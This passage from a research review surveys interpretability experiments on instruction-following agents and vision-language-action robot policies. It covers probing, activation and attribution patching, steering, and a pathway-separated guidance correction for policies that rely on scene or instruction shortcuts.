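Once the agents were trained, the researchers fitted new probes to their recorded activations. The new probes were more accurate for the agent that had trained with a probe than for an ordinary agent, so the extra task had made the target easier to decode. The extra task had a mixed effect on behaviour. The table shows success rates when one object in the grid had an unfamiliar type.

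| Training level | Ordinary agent | Agent trained with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Two targets, "before" | 22% | 35% |
| Two targets, "before" or "after" | 12% | 25% |
| Two targets, some visited two or three times | 17% | 10% |
| Three targets | 7% | 24% |

The results vary widely, with standard deviations of up to 13 points. In another experiment, the agent was asked to name its target at most three times per episode. Its activations were harder to decode than with a probe at every step, but its success with unfamiliar objects on the first two levels was slightly higher, at 42% and 33%. Making activations easier to decode therefore did not reliably improve generalisation.

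Van der Meer and colleagues describe the probe's output as the agent's current objective, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The training labels, derived from the instruction and a record of which objects the agent had already visited, named the object the agent should have been approaching. The output "green ball" could therefore count as correct while the agent walked to the box. A patching test would replace the activations for "ball" with those for "box" and check whether the agent turned round.

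*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) later ran such tests on a language model trained by reward, though not on an instruction-following agent. The model learned board games through GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. A probe could already decode whose turn it was before this training. Training changed how prominent that information was in the middle layers, but steering along the reorganised direction did not by itself determine the move. This result and patching between 100 pairs of boards, which differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves, both suggest that even a prominent, perfectly decodable feature may not control the action.

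### Decoding progress from a policy that ignores nouns

The most detailed recent studies concern VLAs. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, looked for a measure of task progress inside π0.5. They fine-tuned neither the policy nor its parts themselves, but used a released version already trained on VLABench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. For step t of a demonstration that lasts T steps, they defined progress as

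τ = 1 − t/T

so τ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe on an early layer accounted for 95% of the variation in τ.

That probe made little or no use of the instruction. When the researchers changed the noun, for example from "pear" to "apple", but kept the images the same, the probe's output hardly changed. They then trained a new probe at layer 10 on examples that included altered instructions, each labelled as no progress. The new probe distinguished altered instructions from original ones, but it accounted for only 33% of the variation in ordinary progress. The labels were also rough, because nobody had measured how far the arm had come towards the altered goal.

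The researchers next tried to steer the policy along the first probe's direction. Adding

(Δ / ‖w‖²) w

to the activations changes the probe's output by exactly Δ, because w · w = ‖w‖². They used this to move the reading forward by a fifth of the task. Probes at later layers did not register the change, and the policy's actions did not become more like those from later in the demonstration. This was one direction, at one layer, with one size of change, so a different edit might still work.

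Two behavioural tests show that this policy relied little on the object named in the instruction. In a fruit-selection task, the researchers replaced the fruit in the instruction with another fruit in the scene, and the arm still reached for the original one in all 10 episodes. When they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the target and another object, the arm grasped the target in only 3 of 18 episodes. This is a lower bound on how often it chose the right object, because it excludes episodes in which the arm reached the target but failed to grasp it. A probe inside the same policy could distinguish altered instructions from original ones, so information about the noun was present even though it had little effect on the arm's behaviour.

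A decodable signal can be useful even if it doesn't control anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues built an alarm that sounds when decoded progress falls too far behind the expected schedule. They tested it with image disturbances, such as blur, that the competing detectors had not been trained on. Given one disturbed and one normal episode, the alarm ranked the disturbed one as more suspicious 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the best competing detector.

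### How the words reach the action module

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, traced the influence of the instruction through π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both models, the action module, or action expert, starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they describe a short sequence of movements. At each step, it predicts a velocity, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment.

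The two policies connect this module to the vision-language model differently. In π0.5, the action module and the vision-language model share attention at each layer, so the action representations can draw directly on words and image patches. In GR00T N1.7, the vision-language model first encodes the image and instruction. The action module then applies 32 layers, alternating between layers that read this encoding and layers that process only the action. A mask gives it access to the words only at every fourth layer.

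The researchers corrupted the instruction in five ways:

| Corruption | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" |
| More general word | "apple" becomes "fruit" |
| Reversed direction | "left plate" becomes "right plate" |
| Absent object | The noun names something that isn't in the scene |
| Empty instruction | No words at all |

They measured how these changes affected the error between the predicted velocity and the one implied by the recorded demonstration, using 10,000 time steps from LIBERO's ten long tasks. Testing every layer by activation patching would have taken a lot of computing, so they first used an approximation called attribution patching:

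effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the error changes when the activation changes slightly.

By this estimate, reversing directions in the instruction had the largest effects, mainly in the early layers of both policies. Empty instructions also had an effect, especially in GR00T's late layers. Rewording had less effect, and naming an absent object affected GR00T about as much as using a synonym. GR00T responded more to changed nouns, and π0.5 slightly more to changed verbs. The influence of language was concentrated in roughly the first ten layers of GR00T's action module. In π0.5, it was spread over the earliest layers, those around layer 6 and those after layer 12.

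The results for GR00T are more reliable than those for π0.5. When the researchers repeated selected tests with full activation patching, the GR00T results had a correlation of 0.95 with the estimates. For π0.5 the correlation was only 0.09, and for reversed directions the two methods gave opposite signs for the effect. Full patching confirmed strong effects in π0.5's early layers, but the rest of its layer map is tentative.

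The study tests whether language influences the action, but not whether the policy interprets the language correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If "left plate" is changed to "right plate", the prediction moves away from the recorded action whether the policy correctly heads for the right plate or the new wording merely disrupts its prediction. Distinguishing these cases would require running the robot and checking which plate it reached.

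### Scene shortcuts and instruction shortcuts

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks in which a robot arm picks up a named object. They recorded where the arm went, then tested which route through the network had produced that movement. In training, each scene had been paired with a single task, and each target had always been in nearly the same place.

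Suppose a scene had always gone with a request for soup, and the new instruction asks for milk. The arm's destination then depends on what the policy has learned:

| What the policy uses | Where the arm goes |
|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | The soup's usual place in this scene |
| Instruction shortcut | The place where milk stood when training instructions asked for it |
| The named object in the current image | The milk |

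OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene shortcut, and the instruction made little difference to where they reached. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 followed the instruction shortcut, using the word "milk" to recall a location rather than to find the carton.

The researchers then looked at attention from the object's name to the camera image. In π0.5, this attention shifted when an object moved: after a wine bottle was moved, for example, the share of attention on it rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not follow the bottle. Yet all three models usually sent the arm to the old location, so the same failure can have different causes.

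Zhang and colleagues tested whether the attention in π0.5 influenced its movements by separately blocking two routes from the words to the action module. In the grounding route, image patches take in information from the words, and the action module then reads the patches. In the direct route, the action module reads the words. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the moved object in 200 episodes.

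| Version of π0.5 | Closed on the moved object |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29 |
| Grounding route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The grounding route was therefore already helping the arm find the object, while the direct route was pulling it towards the old place. The increase to 64 is stronger evidence than the fall to 0, because general damage to the policy from blocking a route might also reduce successful reaches but would be unlikely to double them. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place.

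The experiment also shows that an attention map can miss a change in behaviour. Blocking the direct route more than doubled reaches to the moved object but barely changed the action module's attention to that object.

### Correcting the route without retraining

Zhang and colleagues turned these tests into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance. At each adjustment, the system computes the normal velocity v and the velocities it would get with each route blocked. Subtracting them from v gives the contribution of the grounding route, v_g, and of the direct route, v_d. The arm then uses

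v + a·v_g − b·v_d

with a = 5 and b = 1.

In a made-up one-dimensional example, positive velocities point toward the moved object and negative ones toward its old place. The normal velocity is −0.2. Blocking the grounding route gives −0.4, so v_g = 0.2, and blocking the direct route gives 0.1, so v_d = −0.3. The corrected velocity is −0.2 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1, which moves the arm toward the object.

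This raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% on LIBERO-PRO's object tasks with changed positions, but lowered it slightly across the original LIBERO tasks, from 96.7% to 95.2%. A rival method that amplified the influence of the whole instruction did not bring this improvement on the object tasks, because it strengthened both routes together.

The correction depends on whether the policy can find the object. Reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. Reaches for the barbecue sauce did not improve, and π0.5's attention had shown little preference for the right bottle. On tasks with a changed instruction, average success rose only from 29.6% to 34.3%. The researchers also chose a and b using some of the starting positions used in the evaluation, so the gains may be slightly smaller on entirely new cases.

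### Information that loses to a habit

*Encoded but Not in Control* found that information about the requested object could be decoded even while the arm reached for another one. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this information does affect the action, but that a learned preference for the familiar object outweighs it. They studied world action models, which learn from demonstrations to predict both movements and future video.

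Their method isolates the effect of the instruction by running the same image with two instructions, one for object A and one for object B. Let Δ_A be the activations at A minus those at B under the first instruction, and Δ_B the same difference under the second. The instruction signal is

I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2

Anything that stays the same under both instructions, such as the objects' colours, cancels out.

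Strengthening this signal at the requested object raised the OpenWAM model's success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%, without further training. Moving the familiar object's signal to the requested object raised it to 50.8%. Both edits test the explanation, but neither would work as an automatic repair because the researcher has to mark where the objects are.

Ji and colleagues also trained the model with linear probes that had to locate the requested object under alternative instructions. Success rose from 5.1% to 65.1% on a benchmark of new instructions for familiar scenes, even though the probes were removed when the model ran. The method resembles Van der Meer and colleagues', but the gain is much clearer. However, the extra training also provided labels for the right object under each instruction, so the gain could come from those labels rather than specifically from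 making the information linearly decodable.

### Steering speed and height

Steering can also change how a robot moves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for units linked to words such as "fast", "slow", "up" and "low". Each unit they examined adds a fixed vector to the network's activations, scaled by the unit's activity. Comparing that vector with the model's vocabulary gives a list of the words it makes more likely. The researchers grouped units with similar lists and set every unit in a group to a fixed value while the policy ran.

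In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's arm move about 28% farther than the "slow" groups on average, though the effect varied greatly with the settings. For "up", changing only the late layers worked nearly as well as changing all layers, and changing only the early layers had little effect.

The researchers then tested π0-FAST on a real robot arm, after training it on demonstrations that varied in height and speed but whose instructions mentioned neither. Steering with the "low" group produced the lowest paths, and steering with the "slow" group produced the smallest predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" groups gave results close to the unmodified policy's. Random groups had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unmodified policy's actions, so the test measured only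 the movements the steered policy predicted at each step.

These experiments support the claim that the units can affect movement. The units' names are less certain, because they come from word lists rather than behaviour. Häon and colleagues warn that one group could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a direction linked to "up" in one setting may behave differently in another.

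### Applying the findings to agents trained by reward

All the experiments on VLAs and world action models described here used policies trained by imitation. The evidence from reward-trained instruction followers comes from the two small-agent studies, which decoded and plotted activations but did not intervene on them. Several things need testing before the VLA findings can be applied to reward-trained agents.

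Instructions may affect behaviour by different routes in different agents. Hill and colleagues' 2017 agent passes the word directly to its memory alongside the image features, a route that researchers could block. Van der Meer and colleagues' agent combines the instruction with the image through FiLM layers, so the words mainly act by changing how the network processes the image, and an instruction shortcut would have to take a different form.

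Reward might also weaken the instruction shortcut, but only if objects move during training, so that recalling an old location lowers the reward. Comparing imitation-trained and reward-trained copies of one VLA could test this if the comparison included moving objects. If reward weakens the shortcut more than imitation does, blocking the direct route should improve the reward-trained copy less.

Progress probes also need a different interpretation in reward-trained agents, because many of these agents learn to estimate their future return. In the ball room, the correct estimate rises from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 as the agent approaches the ball, so the network is trained to produce a signal that tracks progress. Finding that signal with a probe would be unsurprising, and only an intervention could show whether it affects the next action. Unsuccessful exploration also has no completion time, so the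 definition 1 − t/T doesn't apply to it.

InstructRL's policy never receives the instruction, so it has no instruction activations to patch. In Say-Select, researchers can instead read Bob's convention directly from his Q-table. In Hanabi, they could copy activations from a game with a colour hint into an otherwise identical game with a rank hint, then compare the effect in agents trained with the colour instruction and agents trained with the rank instruction.
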